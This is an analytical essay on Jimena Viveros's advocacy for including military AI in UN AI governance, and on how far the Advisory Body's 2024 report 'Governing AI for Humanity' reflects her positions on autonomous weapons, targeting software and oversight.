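# Jimena Viveros on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI and its report "Governing AI for Humanity"

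## The Advisory Body, its remit and Viveros's place on it

Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez is a Mexican international lawyer who works on artificial intelligence, peace and security. From October 2023 she sat on the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of experts whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked to recommend how the world should govern AI. The group published an interim report in December 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024 and is the UN's main expert report on the subject. Viveros held that global governance of AI had to cover its use by armed forces and its effects on peace and security. Whether the final report covered military AI as she wanted depends on both its text and what the Advisory Body was free to address.

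Military AI includes more than autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. It also includes decision support systems, which analyse data and suggest targets or actions to a human commander, who still makes the decision. Armed forces also use AI for logistics, maintenance and personnel management, and the UN's phrase "military domain" covers all of these uses. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whichever tool a force uses, so commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters and keep harm to civilians proportionate. Much of the technology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both civilian and military purposes, which makes it hard to separate civilian AI from military AI.

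### Origin and membership

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a plan for the UN's work on digital technology. Peace was part of the proposal from the start. CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body* reported that the body would give guidance on AI that is "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable and promotes peace". Guterres convened it three years later, after the release of ChatGPT. Boulanin writes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that ChatGPT's success helped to put AI on the UN Security Council's agenda. Guterres announced the Advisory Body at the Council's first formal session on AI, on 18 July 2023.

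His technology envoy, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, ran the selection. Gill's office issued a public call in August and had more than 1,600 names by the end of the month, as TIME's *How the U.N. Plans to Shape the Future of AI* reported. Member states sent in others. The draft terms then allowed for up to 32 members; the final version provided for 38 and a member secretary. Annex A of the United Nations report lists 39 names, including Gill's. They came from 33 countries, and 20 were women. Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired the group. Its members included executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, serving officials from the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, and academics from China and Russia.

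All the members served in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), issued on the day of the launch, lists Viveros under Mexico, with her post at the country's Supreme Court, but she did not speak for the Mexican government. She therefore did not represent the position Mexican diplomats had taken that May in UN talks on autonomous weapons, where they argued for stricter wording than the United States, Britain or Russia would accept.

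### The terms of reference

The one-page terms of reference, Annex B of the United Nations report, set two deadlines for the Advisory Body. It had to deliver "a high-level analysis of options" for the international governance of AI by 31 December 2023. After feedback on that paper, it had to submit a second by 31 August 2024, which might include "detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". The members could set up working groups on specific topics. A small secretariat in Gill's office supported them, and outside donors funded the work.

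The agency clause drew criticism before the body had met. Aki Enkenberg, who led work on digital cooperation at Finland's foreign ministry, told TIME that it was a "hasty move" and that the UN should first have checked whether its existing bodies left a gap. Gill denied that the wording biased the outcome. The members could only advise. *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (Henshall, 2023) noted that the group would have "little power itself" and that its influence would depend on what member states chose to build afterwards.

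Another clause, which matters more for military AI, required the Advisory Body to "avoid duplication with existing forums and processes" on AI, to use those forums instead, and to respect current UN structures and the prerogatives of states, regions and industry.

The terms neither mention military uses nor exclude them; they give the subject as "the international governance of artificial intelligence". The UN could have limited the body to civilian applications, as Britain did for the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park a few days after the body's launch in 2023. Boulanin writes that observers saw the summit's limit as an effort not to compete with existing processes.

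The officials who launched the body did not settle the point either. In his remarks on 26 October 2023, printed in the United Nations' *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres listed disinformation, bias, surveillance, invasion of privacy and fraud as harms, and warned that malicious use could threaten democracy. He did not mention weapons or armed forces. The United Nations' announcement of the launch, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body* (2023), lists the immediate tasks as building scientific consensus on risks, using AI for the UN's development goals and strengthening international cooperation. It does not mention military use either. Global Issues' *New UN Advisory Body aims to harness AI for the common good* (2023) reported that Gill took a question about misinformation.

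The United Nations' *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a less public paper, a funding request that Gill's office and two partner organisations drew up in November 2023. Its case for the project includes the risk that AI, without a global approach, will "negatively impact international peace and security", and it lists the UN's disarmament office among the agencies with which the secretariat planned to work closely. The organisers therefore had security in mind, but the two working groups described in the paper dealt with international norms, including human rights, and with AI for development. The fairest reading is probably that any member could raise military AI, but nobody had been assigned it.

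### Weapons talks already under way

The duplication clause left more or less room depending on what other UN forums were doing. The oldest of these forums was in Geneva, where states had discussed autonomous weapons for a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. A group of governmental experts had led these talks since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

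Boulanin describes the group's two sessions of 2023. By then most states favoured a two-tier approach, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. In May the chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, circulated an ambitious draft that described an autonomous weapon in roughly the terms given above. China found the language unclear, Russia thought the group had not discussed it enough, and the description was dropped. Provisions on accountability were also dropped, apart from a reference to training operators. The states agreed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, a formula Boulanin calls "rather tautological". In November they gave the group two more years to work out elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature".

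Meanwhile, frustration with the talks in Geneva had moved part of the debate to New York. On 1 November 2023, six days after Guterres launched the Advisory Body, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved an Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report back within a year, and it put the subject on the Assembly's future agenda.

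Guterres also pointed states to a separate process for military AI in the July speech to the Security Council in which he announced the Advisory Body. *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), reproduces much of the speech. The Advisory Body was to report on options for governing AI. Separately, in his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, Guterres would call on states to start a multilateral process on "norms, rules and principles around military applications of AI". He also backed a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons without human control, and that same month he urged states to conclude a treaty to that effect by 2026.

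All this gave a member who preferred to leave weapons out a respectable argument. Russia's delegate had already made a version of it at the July session, saying that the Geneva convention was the proper place to discuss military AI. But the argument applies only to autonomous weapons, which were the subject of Geneva's mandate. Decision support systems appear to have had no comparable forum at the UN in 2023. The process in the *New Agenda for Peace* was still only a recommendation, and the first summit on the wider military uses of AI, in The Hague that February, was a Dutch and South Korean initiative outside the UN. Under the clause, the Advisory Body was also to draw on existing forums, which is compatible with recommending what those forums should do. On a strict reading, the clause discouraged a second negotiation on autonomous weapons but did not forbid a chapter on military AI.

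### Viveros's background and her title

Much of Viveros's career before 2023 concerned war and its legal aftermath. Her entry in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* mentions work at the International Criminal Court and the UN's ad hoc tribunals, which a longer biography from HCSS, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, identifies as those for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. She also worked at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and at the UN mission in Colombia that verified the disarmament of the FARC guerrillas. The biographies give no dates or job titles for these posts, so it is unclear how senior she was. When Guterres appointed her, she was chief of staff and head legal adviser to Justice Loretta Ortiz at Mexico's Supreme Court.

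Her research relates more directly to the Advisory Body's subject. She was finishing a doctorate at the University of Cologne, under the international lawyer Claus Kreß, on how AI and autonomous weapons affect the law and policy of international peace and security, with proposals for global governance. She had also published on military AI before joining the body, including *Autonomous Weapons Systems: The Accountability Conundrum* in 2021.

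Other members had similar backgrounds, and any of them could have brought up military uses. Gill had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and had chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led a Defense AI and Arms Control Network, and He Ruimin, Singapore's chief AI officer, had commanded naval vessels.

ICRAC's *Jimena Viveros* describes her as a member of the Advisory Body "serving as Co-Lead for Peace and Security", a title that would distinguish her from other members. The page is her profile at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scholars who work on limits to military robots. Official records do not confirm the title. The United Nations membership page lists no such role for any member, and Annex A of the final report identifies the two co-chairs and two co-rapporteurs but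 gives no roles for the other members. UNU's *Global AI Governance* (2024), the UN University's notice of a talk she gave in Tokyo that July on AI and international security, introduces her as a member, as do the OECD's *Jimena Viveros* and the ICRC's *Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez*.

The HCSS biography is the most useful comparison, since it matches the ICRAC profile almost word for word but lacks the phrase about co-leading. It also looks older, as the newest publication it lists dates from November 2024, while the ICRAC text runs to March 2025. The co-lead title may well be accurate, because the terms allowed working groups and someone must have led the three expert consultations on peace and security that the Advisory Body held in spring 2024. However, the title rests on her own biography, and the profile does not name the other co-lead.

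### What "majority consensus" means

No passage in the final report is signed, so even a confirmed title would not show which sentences are Viveros's. The report's opening page describes the text as "a majority consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

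A recommendation in the report is thus one that most of the 39 members could accept, and its inclusion does not show that Viveros, Manyika or anyone else in particular argued for it. An omission is just as hard to interpret, because a majority may have opposed the point, a minority may have objected strongly enough that the others let it go, or nobody may have pressed it. Where the report agrees with Viveros's published arguments, she may have influenced it, but Gill, Zeng or an outside expert could also have made the case.

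The members also had help with the writing. The United Nations funding request budgeted up to $63,317 for help drafting the interim report, including consultants to research and prepare material. In August 2023, TIME asked Gill whether such a large group would give the secretariat outsized influence over the text. He said the secretariat would not seek to influence the findings.

Several members described some of their negotiations to the press at Davos in January 2024. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*, Manyika said about 400 meetings in just over two months had gone into the interim report. Asked what the members had disagreed about, he mentioned differences between the global North and South, present versus long-term risks, and how soon to settle on an institutional model. He did not mention military AI. Marietje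 Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and one of the two rapporteurs, said that members each pressed the points they cared about and kept discussing "what can we all include?"

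## Her case for including military AI, from the interim report to the consultations of 2024

The Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after its launch. In a press release that day, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) presented seven proposed functions for international AI governance as the core of the report. The report mentions weapons and armed conflict throughout, usually in a sentence or two, and comparing later texts with those passages shows what had changed by September 2024.

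### Weapons and conflict in the interim report

The members addressed military AI most directly in the list of risks. In paragraph 29, on page 8 of the United Nations edition, they cited "credible evidence" of growing use of AI systems with autonomous functions on the battlefield, and thought a new arms race might be under way. They wrote that "autonomous targeting and harming of human beings by machines" was a red line that nobody should cross. The paragraph does not define autonomous targeting or name anyone to enforce the line. The members left enforcement to the consultations, in a list of questions at the end of the document.

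Box 3, on pages 9 and 10, groups risks by who or what is vulnerable to them. Autonomous weapons appear under individuals, as a threat to life, and again under society, in an entry on international and national security that also includes disinformation. "Military and policing uses" have a separate entry. The box describes each risk in only a few words and does not rank them.

None of the five guiding principles mentions weapons or armed forces. But the explanation of the fifth, which anchors AI governance in the UN Charter, refers to the Charter's commitment to peace and security and to UN agencies' earlier work on arms control. The introduction also lists international humanitarian law among the norms that apply to AI. That law applies mainly in armed conflict, so the members evidently did not think of their subject as purely civilian.

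Security comes up more often in the seven functions. The first includes an observatory to coordinate research on AI's effects, including those on peace and security. The sixth, monitoring and emergency response, is based largely on security risks: easier access to weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and dual-use AI that powers lethal autonomous weapons. Under the seventh, on compliance, the members could not rule out a need for binding global norms. They noted that states were already discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Geneva convention, and that the UN has "unique legitimacy to elaborate norms" on challenges to international security. In their table of timeframes, they gave two to three years for negotiating norms and three for enforcement and verification.

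The interim report treated military AI as part of its subject but proposed nothing specific for it. The members did not back the 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons that Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly urged that October. They also did not mention decision support systems for targeting.

The plans for the next phase were ambiguous about security. In paragraph 81 of the United Nations text, the members named six areas for closer study: open source, finance, standard setting, intellectual property, human rights and the future of work. An annex has a longer list of themes for deep dives (the body's term for expert consultations on one subject), which includes "National Security". None of the five working groups in the annex was on security.

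### The argument in her own words

Viveros published two articles on military AI while the Advisory Body was preparing its final report, one in April 2024 and one in early September. Neither discusses the body's internal work. None of her statements from October 2023 to September 2024, in English or Spanish, appears to describe what she argued within the body. She made her case most fully later, in November 2024, in an interview from 2025 or after, and in July 2026. These later accounts are good evidence of her views but weaker evidence of what she told her colleagues.

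Viveros treats AI as inherently dual-use. In *Why Should the UN “Govern AI for Humanity”*, published on the international law blog Opinio Juris in November 2024, she observed that most governance efforts leave out military uses and aim to regulate only the civilian domain, or at least to regulate it first. She called this separation "illusory and a pragmatic impossibility". Openly available models put the technology within reach of criminal and terrorist groups, and rules that cover only civilian AI stop applying when someone repurposes a system.

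By July 2026 she had more examples. In *Piercing the Veil*, Viveros Álvarez (2026) pointed to SpaceX's Starlink, a civilian satellite internet service that carried Ukrainian military communications, and to reports that the United States had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Google, Meta and OpenAI had lifted restrictions on military use of their systems. She also warned of "forum shopping", in which actors exploit gaps between civilian and military rules to escape oversight.

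These cases show that the technology and the companies behind it move easily between civilian and military uses, but lawmakers can still distinguish the two. The European Union's AI Act does so by purpose, exempting systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security ends. Viveros mentions this exemption and objects that it leads to inconsistent oversight of security and surveillance uses. That is a better argument than saying the distinction is impossible, because it addresses what a workable distinction leaves uncovered.

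Her second step is about the severity of the harm. In the later interview, with Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, she described peace and security as the area with "the highest stakes and most human rights violations", where those responsible act with impunity and victims have no remedy. She had made the legal part of this argument while still a member, in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which Opinio Juris published on 5 April 2024. A court cannot hold a machine liable, so if no human controls the decision to use force, it becomes hard to say who is responsible, a problem lawyers call the accountability gap.

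In the April article, Viveros applied the point to drone swarms, groups of autonomous weapons that share information and act as one. She argued that no operator could meaningfully control thousands of drones at once, and that a single faulty unit that mistook a school bus for a target could pass the error to all the others. She wanted the proposed 2026 treaty to ban such swarms. Her claim that large swarms already count as weapons of mass destruction is bold because, as she conceded, there is no agreed threshold of destruction. Her remark that an attacker could turn a swarm on civilians in peacetime, when international humanitarian law does not apply, is more useful for her wider position. Rules written only for armed forces at war would not cover such an attack, which helps to explain why she speaks of "peace and security" and not only of the military domain.

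Third, Viveros blames institutional habits and secrecy for keeping military AI out. In November 2024 she attributed the civilian-only approach to "policy-makers from certain States" who want to handle security at national level. She did not name the states. She told Rutkowska that the approach came from silos and from arguments about "the veiled nature of national security".

Because military systems, she argues, often begin as civilian products, she wants safeguards over the whole life of a system, from design and development through use to decommissioning. Rules that applied only on the battlefield, or only until the developer sold the product, would cover too little of it. The November article adds export and import controls, to keep unsafe models from states and armed groups, and an international body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. These demands go much further than a chapter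 on military AI in a UN report. In 2026 she set out two tiers, with bans for the worst uses and graduated regulation for the rest. The bans would cover fully autonomous weapons and decision support systems that operate without human oversight.

### A worked example: software that proposes targets

Viveros Álvarez described the harm she has in mind most clearly in a post for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, dated 4 September 2024, about two weeks before the final report came out. She argued that the long debate on autonomous weapons had drawn attention away from decision support systems, which armed forces were already using to choose targets.

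She described a hypothetical system for finding people who collaborate with known enemy commanders. It draws on military surveillance, intercepted communications, photographs, social media connections and the places people visit. It looks for patterns similar to those in its training data, then recommends an action, such as bombing the building where the suspects live. But the software may flag someone because of a trivial link, such as having gone to the same school as another person or having an acquaintance in common. The system may also find a pattern where none exists.

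Viveros doubted that leaving the decision to strike to a human, the usual reassurance about systems that recommend targets, is much of a safeguard in practice. Under time pressure, military staff tend to act on a recommendation without checking it properly, which is known as automation bias. The speed of the software makes this worse, because it can propose targets faster than anyone can review them, until human control amounts to "merely pressing a button". Even a 2% error rate would then put 200 people in danger by mistake on a list of 10,000 names. She therefore thought that AI in targeting decisions could affect far more lives than autonomous weapons.

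The example also illustrates her point about dual-use technology. Technology companies sell models to armed forces, and Viveros thought these models had probably already been trained on personal or biometric data collected in civilian life. The EU restricts real-time biometric identification by police in public places, but she found no comparable rule for armed conflict, since the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions did not have data in mind. An air strike may therefore depend on data collected years earlier that a civilian regulator could have protected. Outsiders can rarely check this, because armed forces withhold details of their systems and training data on grounds of national security.

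The post gives no measured error rates and no documented strike that went wrong in this way. It also does not compare the software with human analysts, who misidentify people too. Supporters who say the software improves precision would ask for that comparison. Some outside evidence supports the post's point about data. In April 2025 ICRAC (2025), the association of scholars that hosts her profile, cited the post in a submission to Guterres. The submission also drew on Human Rights Watch research, which found that the Israeli military's AI targeting tools in Gaza relied on continuing surveillance of all the territory's Palestinian residents, including data from before the war.

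Viveros opposed relying on AI to identify, select and engage targets, but she did not conclude that armed forces should give up AI. She wanted effective human judgment before and throughout any operation, and argued that decision support systems should undergo the same legal review as new weapons.

### The case for leaving military AI out

Few people have publicly argued, under their own names, for keeping military AI out of the UN's wider work on AI, but the case for doing so is serious. The most familiar argument is that specialised forums already exist. Russia's delegate cited the Geneva convention as one at the Security Council in July 2023. The US government made a broader version of the argument in its published feedback on the interim report. It wrote that AI's risks depend on the context of use, that existing sectoral institutions were better placed to address them than any "one-size-fits-all"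 approach, and that the UN should not duplicate their work. Its examples were food security and weather forecasting, and it did not mention weapons. The same reasoning would favour handling autonomous weapons in Geneva, but that is an inference, not a stated American position on the Advisory Body's scope.

In 2026 Viveros Álvarez conceded that the Geneva group had built legitimacy and considerable expertise, but said it had produced few results. She quoted critics who call the talks a "road to nowhere" and the consensus rule a "veto power". Her 2024 post on targeting probably gives the better answer, because the software it describes falls outside the group's mandate.

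National security is a stronger objection than she allows. She writes in her own post that an adversary can craft inputs that trick a targeting system into misclassifying what it sees. This is presumably easier for someone who knows how the system works, so armed forces have a sound reason for some of their secrecy. She replies that no state can contain the problem alone, because armed groups can repurpose the technology and the effects cross borders. As models for a solution, she cites the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which deal with both the benefits and the dangers of a technology.

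Those precedents support her case only in part. They show that governments will sometimes accept inspection of dual-use technology. But the atomic agency's inspectors mainly check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and they do not supervise the nuclear powers' arsenals. The chemical weapons organisation enforces a ban on weapons that its members have renounced. Neither body governs how armed forces use technology they intend to keep, which includes most military AI.

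Including military AI could also block agreement on everything else. This tactical objection is easier to infer from diplomats' conduct than to find in their speeches. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on AI for sustainable development, which the United States had sponsored with more than 120 other countries. American officials said the negotiations took just over 40 hours. The Geneva talks were by then in their second decade and had produced no treaty. A negotiator who wanted a scientific panel or a fund for poorer countries had good reason to keep military AI separate.

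Viveros has answered a related objection, that her approach would "militarize" civilian AI. She wrote in 2026 that it would not, and that it merely recognises that some systems serve both civilian and military purposes. She has said less about the risk of deadlock. Her position implies that a civilian-only agreement is worth less than it seems, since it does not cover the most dangerous uses, but a government that needs help with computing power or training might reasonably accept one anyway.

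### The consultations of spring 2024

Security moved up the advisory body's agenda. In December 2023 the members had left it out of the six areas they named for closer study, but Annex D of the final report lists three deep dives on peace and security, on 12 April, 29 April and 20 May 2024, more than on any other subject. A United Nations summary gives a total of 18 deep dives, so if that figure counts sessions, peace and security took up one in six.

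The three deep dives took place early enough to affect the final report. According to a United Nations timeline, the members met in Geneva from 11 to 13 March and in Singapore on 28 and 29 May, and drafted the report after that. All three deep dives fell between the two meetings, the last of them eight days before the Singapore meeting.

It is unclear who brought about the change. The UN's summary of the consultations does not name the people who led or attended the three sessions. Viveros is the obvious candidate to have led them, since her ICRAC profile gives her the title of co-lead, but the profile does not mention the sessions. Yi Zeng is another candidate. An HCSS programme lists both on a panel organised by the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, about the wider security concerns raised by weaponised AI. Both were commissioners of that group,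 which is separate from the Advisory Body.

In May the Advisory Body also polled experts on AI risks in its AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which drew 348 respondents from 68 countries. Seventy-five per cent were concerned or very concerned about states' use of AI in armed conflict, and 78 per cent about damage to information, such as disinformation. If everyone answered both questions, the gap is about ten people, which is too small to rank one concern above the other.

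The organisers invited the respondents rather than sampling experts at random, so the percentages describe only that group, not AI experts in general or the public. They also do not measure how likely the harm is. Still, three-quarters of a broad group of experts shared the worry about military AI, which suggests that it was not limited to a few arms control lawyers. The percentages lend less support to the rest of Viveros's case, because a respondent could be very concerned about AI in war and still want the Geneva group or national governments to deal with it.

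## What the final report says about military AI

Most of what the Advisory Body wrote about military AI is in Box 3, "AI and national and international security", on page 30 of the United Nations report. The box is in the introductory chapter, under the heading "Risks of AI", and has fewer than 500 words in a document of about 100 pages. It accompanies paragraph 25, where the members observe that autonomous weapons and the use of AI for public security raise "serious legal, security and humanitarian questions". In the box, they go further and say what governments should do.

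### Box 3

The members first describe AI as "not simply dual-use but inherently 're-purposable'", without explaining the difference. Presumably "dual-use" suggests a product with two known markets, whereas anyone can put a re-purposable system to a use its developer never planned. They then say that the growing use of AI by police and border guards raises concerns about due process, surveillance and accountability. The scope is therefore wider than the military domain and close to the "peace and security" that Viveros writes about.

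The members then list five challenges of military AI: new arms races, a lower threshold for conflict, a blurred line between war and peace, the spread of the technology to non-state actors, and "derogation" from international humanitarian law. Lawyers usually reserve "derogation" for a departure that the rules themselves permit, so the members probably meant erosion. They say the principles at risk are military necessity, distinction, proportionality and the limitation of unnecessary suffering. They do not rank the five challenges or give examples or evidence for any of them.

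The members then write that, "on legal and moral grounds", nobody should use AI to automate "kill decisions". They also want states to commit not to use military AI in armed conflict in ways that breach international law. This adds little, since the law already binds states, and it resembles the 2023 Geneva formula that Boulanin called tautological. But the members include human rights law as well as humanitarian law, which fits Viveros's argument in her September 2024 post on targeting. She held that the two bodies of law can apply together to military data, because armed forces may gather the data before a war starts and the consequences may outlast the fighting.

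The members' most concrete demand is that governments act on the call by Guterres and the Red Cross president to finish a new treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They report that 120 states support such a treaty, but the box does not name them. That is fewer than the 164 that voted for the Austrian-led resolution of November 2023, which is unsurprising because the resolution asked for views and did not commit states to a treaty.

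The members did not describe the treaty they wanted. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, states in the Geneva talks still disagreed about which autonomous weapons to prohibit and which to restrict.

The members went further on red lines than most of those states. They thought it "essential to identify clear red lines" around unlawful uses, and gave "relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously" as an example. Most states in Geneva favoured a two-tier approach, under which some weapons that do this would stay legal, subject to limits. Read literally, the members' red line has no such exception. It would prohibit even a defensive system that uses AI to shoot down missiles faster than a person could react, which the members may not have intended. It does not cover decision support systems, which leave the attack to a human.

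The passage on legal reviews may cover software that only recommends a strike, because it treats uses of AI as separate from weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The members want states to go further and require manufacturers, through contracts and other means, to carry out legal and technical reviews. They also want states to develop their own reviews of both weapons and "the use of AI".

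Viveros wants such reviews too, but she doubts they will be enough. In her September post, she objected that armed forces are already testing these systems in the field, and that an advertised success rate can mislead when a system keeps learning from new data. A manufacturer reviewing its own product also has an incentive to pass it.

The report also calls on states to agree on how to test, evaluate, verify and validate AI for security and military use, and to share good practice. States should control powerful systems throughout their life, including when they decommission them, to keep them away from criminals and terrorists. Independent "advisory boards" could scrutinise military AI to improve transparency, and companies should consider how to prevent misuse. The report does not explain who would appoint the boards or whether they would see classified material, without which they could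 do little.

The members make requests or suggestions in eleven of the fifteen sentences in Box 3 and only describe in the other four. Their requests vary in strength. They "urge" states only to follow up the treaty call, which is also the only request with a date. They consider red lines essential but do not say who should draw them. They say states "should" carry out reviews, agree on testing methods and control systems throughout their life cycle, but only that advisory boards "could" exist. They assign no budget or UN organ to any request. The box still goes clearly further than the interim report, which had a red line on autonomous targeting but made no specific proposals for military AI and did not support the 2026 deadline.

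### The seven recommendations

The members recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build capacity, a global fund, a framework for training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of the seven mandates mentions weapons, armed forces or armed conflict.

The treaty call is also missing from the 15-page executive summary and from the conclusion. The summary says that autonomous weapons raise serious questions, but not that the Advisory Body wanted states to act on them by 2026.

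The mandates do not exclude military AI either. The scientific panel would report every year on "capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties" and could issue extra reports on new risks. Governments could use the policy dialogue to share incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The panel or the dialogue could therefore take up military uses if its members wished. But the advisory body suggests that the panel study civilian fields, namely health care, energy, education, finance, agriculture, climate, trade and employment, all drawn from the UN's development goals.

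Paragraph 105 of the UN report offers a possible reason. The members write that global governance of all aspects of AI is "impossible and undesirable", given states' diverging interests. They do not name the aspects they would leave out, but military use is an obvious candidate. Under their terms of reference, they also had to avoid duplicating existing forums. That explains why they did not propose a second negotiation on weapons, but it explains less well why they did not ask the panel to study military AI, since a scientific report does not compete with treaty talks and might help them.

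### "Civilian applications"

One sentence in the report, in paragraph lxi of the executive summary, does set a limit: "The focus should be on civilian applications of AI." It follows a description of the proposed AI office as a small, agile body that would draw on existing UN resources.

The main text on the office, paragraphs 178 to 189, does not repeat the summary's sentence on civilian applications, though paragraph 186 has the sentence that precedes it in the summary almost word for word. The sentence on civilian applications is also missing from the formal wording of the recommendation and from Box 15, which lists the office's possible tasks for its first year. Someone may have added it to the summary late, or cut it from the main text and overlooked the summary. Either way, the limit is a comment on the recommendation and not part of it, and a "focus" on civilian uses is weaker than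 a ban on work on military ones.

Even so, the staffing plans suggest that the members intended this. In the summary, they list six UN bodies that could lend staff to the office, including the telecommunication union, UNESCO and the human rights office, but not the UN's disarmament office.

Paragraph 203 makes the limit in paragraph lxi hard to apply. The members compare AI with civil aviation and shipping, where civilian applications are easy to separate from military ones, and note that "this is not the case with general-purpose AI". The office would therefore have to concentrate on civilian applications that, according to the report, are hard to separate from military ones. Two months later, Viveros Álvarez objected to civilian-only governance because she considered the separation "illusory", and her objection applies to paragraph lxi too.

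In June 2025, member states were negotiating the terms of the scientific panel and the dialogue, and a draft confined both to non-military applications. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, warned that month that this limit could exclude many dual-use systems with clear implications for human rights. It was criticising the draft, not the Advisory Body's report, where the comparable sentence covers only the AI office.

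### Footnotes and the possible agency

The report's footnotes also mention military AI. Footnote 5 of the summary, repeated as footnote 29 in the main text, lists UN bodies that could contribute to the policy dialogue, including the Office for Disarmament Affairs "on regulating AI in military systems". Some of the drafters therefore expected the dialogue to discuss military AI, even though its mandate does not mention the subject. Footnote 27 lists legal instruments on which the dialogue could build, including the Geneva Conventions and eleven principles on autonomous weapons that states had adopted in Geneva.

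In footnote 13, the members list the use of AI in armed conflict among the issues that matter to certain regions but seldom reach the agendas of the major AI initiatives. They cite their May 2024 expert poll, in which respondents rated their concern from 1 to 5. Average concern about state use of AI in armed conflict was 4.03 among respondents from the UN's Western group, which includes the United States, and 4.20 among everyone else.

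The differences among non-Western regions were larger. African respondents averaged 4.45 and those from Latin America and the Caribbean 4.43, while respondents from Asia-Pacific averaged 3.93 and those from Eastern Europe 3.69, both below the Western average. Some samples were small, with only 30 respondents from Latin America and the Caribbean and 13 from Eastern Europe, but the results suggest particular concern in Africa and Latin America rather than a general divide between the West and the rest of the world.

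The three consultations on peace and security had less visible effect on the report than one would expect from their number. Paragraph 126 lists the subject among the consultation topics, but the lesson the members draw there is that AI could speed up progress on the development goals.

The advisory body's terms of reference invited proposals for an international AI agency, but its members decided not to recommend one. They concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with enforcement powers, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The report's strongest language on enforcement outside Box 3 is nevertheless about such an agency. Paragraph 209 lists what it might do: monitor AI systems that might threaten international peace and security or cause grave breaches of humanitarian law, verify that states meet their obligations, and promote peaceful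 uses. In November 2024, Viveros called for a similar body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.

The red lines in Box 3 depend on such an agency or treaty, because nobody would monitor compliance without one. In footnote 14, the members accept that a red line works only if it has global support and someone monitors compliance. They also acknowledge that this would be difficult. The International Atomic Energy Agency, one of Viveros's models, deals with weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expect AI weapons to be "neither".

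*Governing AI for Humanity* suggests that the scientific panel keep reviewing whether an agency is needed, and lists developments that might justify one, such as uncontrollable systems or signs of superintelligence. The list does not include military use as such. The report also warns that waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late. A later paper, Viveros Álvarez's *The prerequisite for AI global governance*, goes further and calls for rules that are "proactive and preventive rather than reactive".

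### Her positions and the text

The table compares Viveros's main positions with the closest passages in the final report. A "recommendation" is one of the report's seven numbered recommendations, an "exhortation" tells states or companies what they should do, and an "observation" describes a risk or a possibility. Some of her positions are on record only from November 2024 or later, so the table shows where she and the report agree, not whether she influenced it.

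| Her position | Closest passage in the final report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dual-use, so rules for civilian AI alone are not enough | "Re-purposable" technology (Box 3); no easy civilian-military boundary (paragraph 203) | Observation |
| Ban fully autonomous weapons | Treaty call and red line on autonomous targeting (Box 3) | Exhortation |
| Review decision support systems as strictly as weapons | Reviews of "the use of AI" (Box 3), without naming these systems | Exhortation, in general terms |
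| Do not rely on AI to identify and propose targets | "AI-assisted targeting" in a list of risks (Box 4) | Observation; no demand |
| Safeguards from design to decommissioning | Controls over the whole life of a system (Box 3) | Exhortation |
| Export and import controls | Controls to keep AI from criminals and terrorists (Box 3), with no mention of trade | Absent |
| An international body to monitor and enforce | Functions of a possible future agency (paragraph 209) | Observation |
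| Military AI within the UN's main work on AI | Disarmament office as a possible contributor to the dialogue (footnote 5) | Absent from the recommendations |

The report is closest to Viveros's views on autonomous weapons, where Guterres, the Red Cross and 120 states had already taken a position, and furthest from them on decision support systems, which she thought could affect more lives. Its life-cycle controls closely match her call for safeguards "from sourcing to deployment to decommissioning" in Rutkowska's interview *Inclusive AI bridging global governance and local realities* (2025 or later). However, the members present controls up to decommissioning in the box mainly as a way to keep systems from dangerous groups, whereas Viveros wants them to bind armed forces as well.

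### Who wrote Box 3

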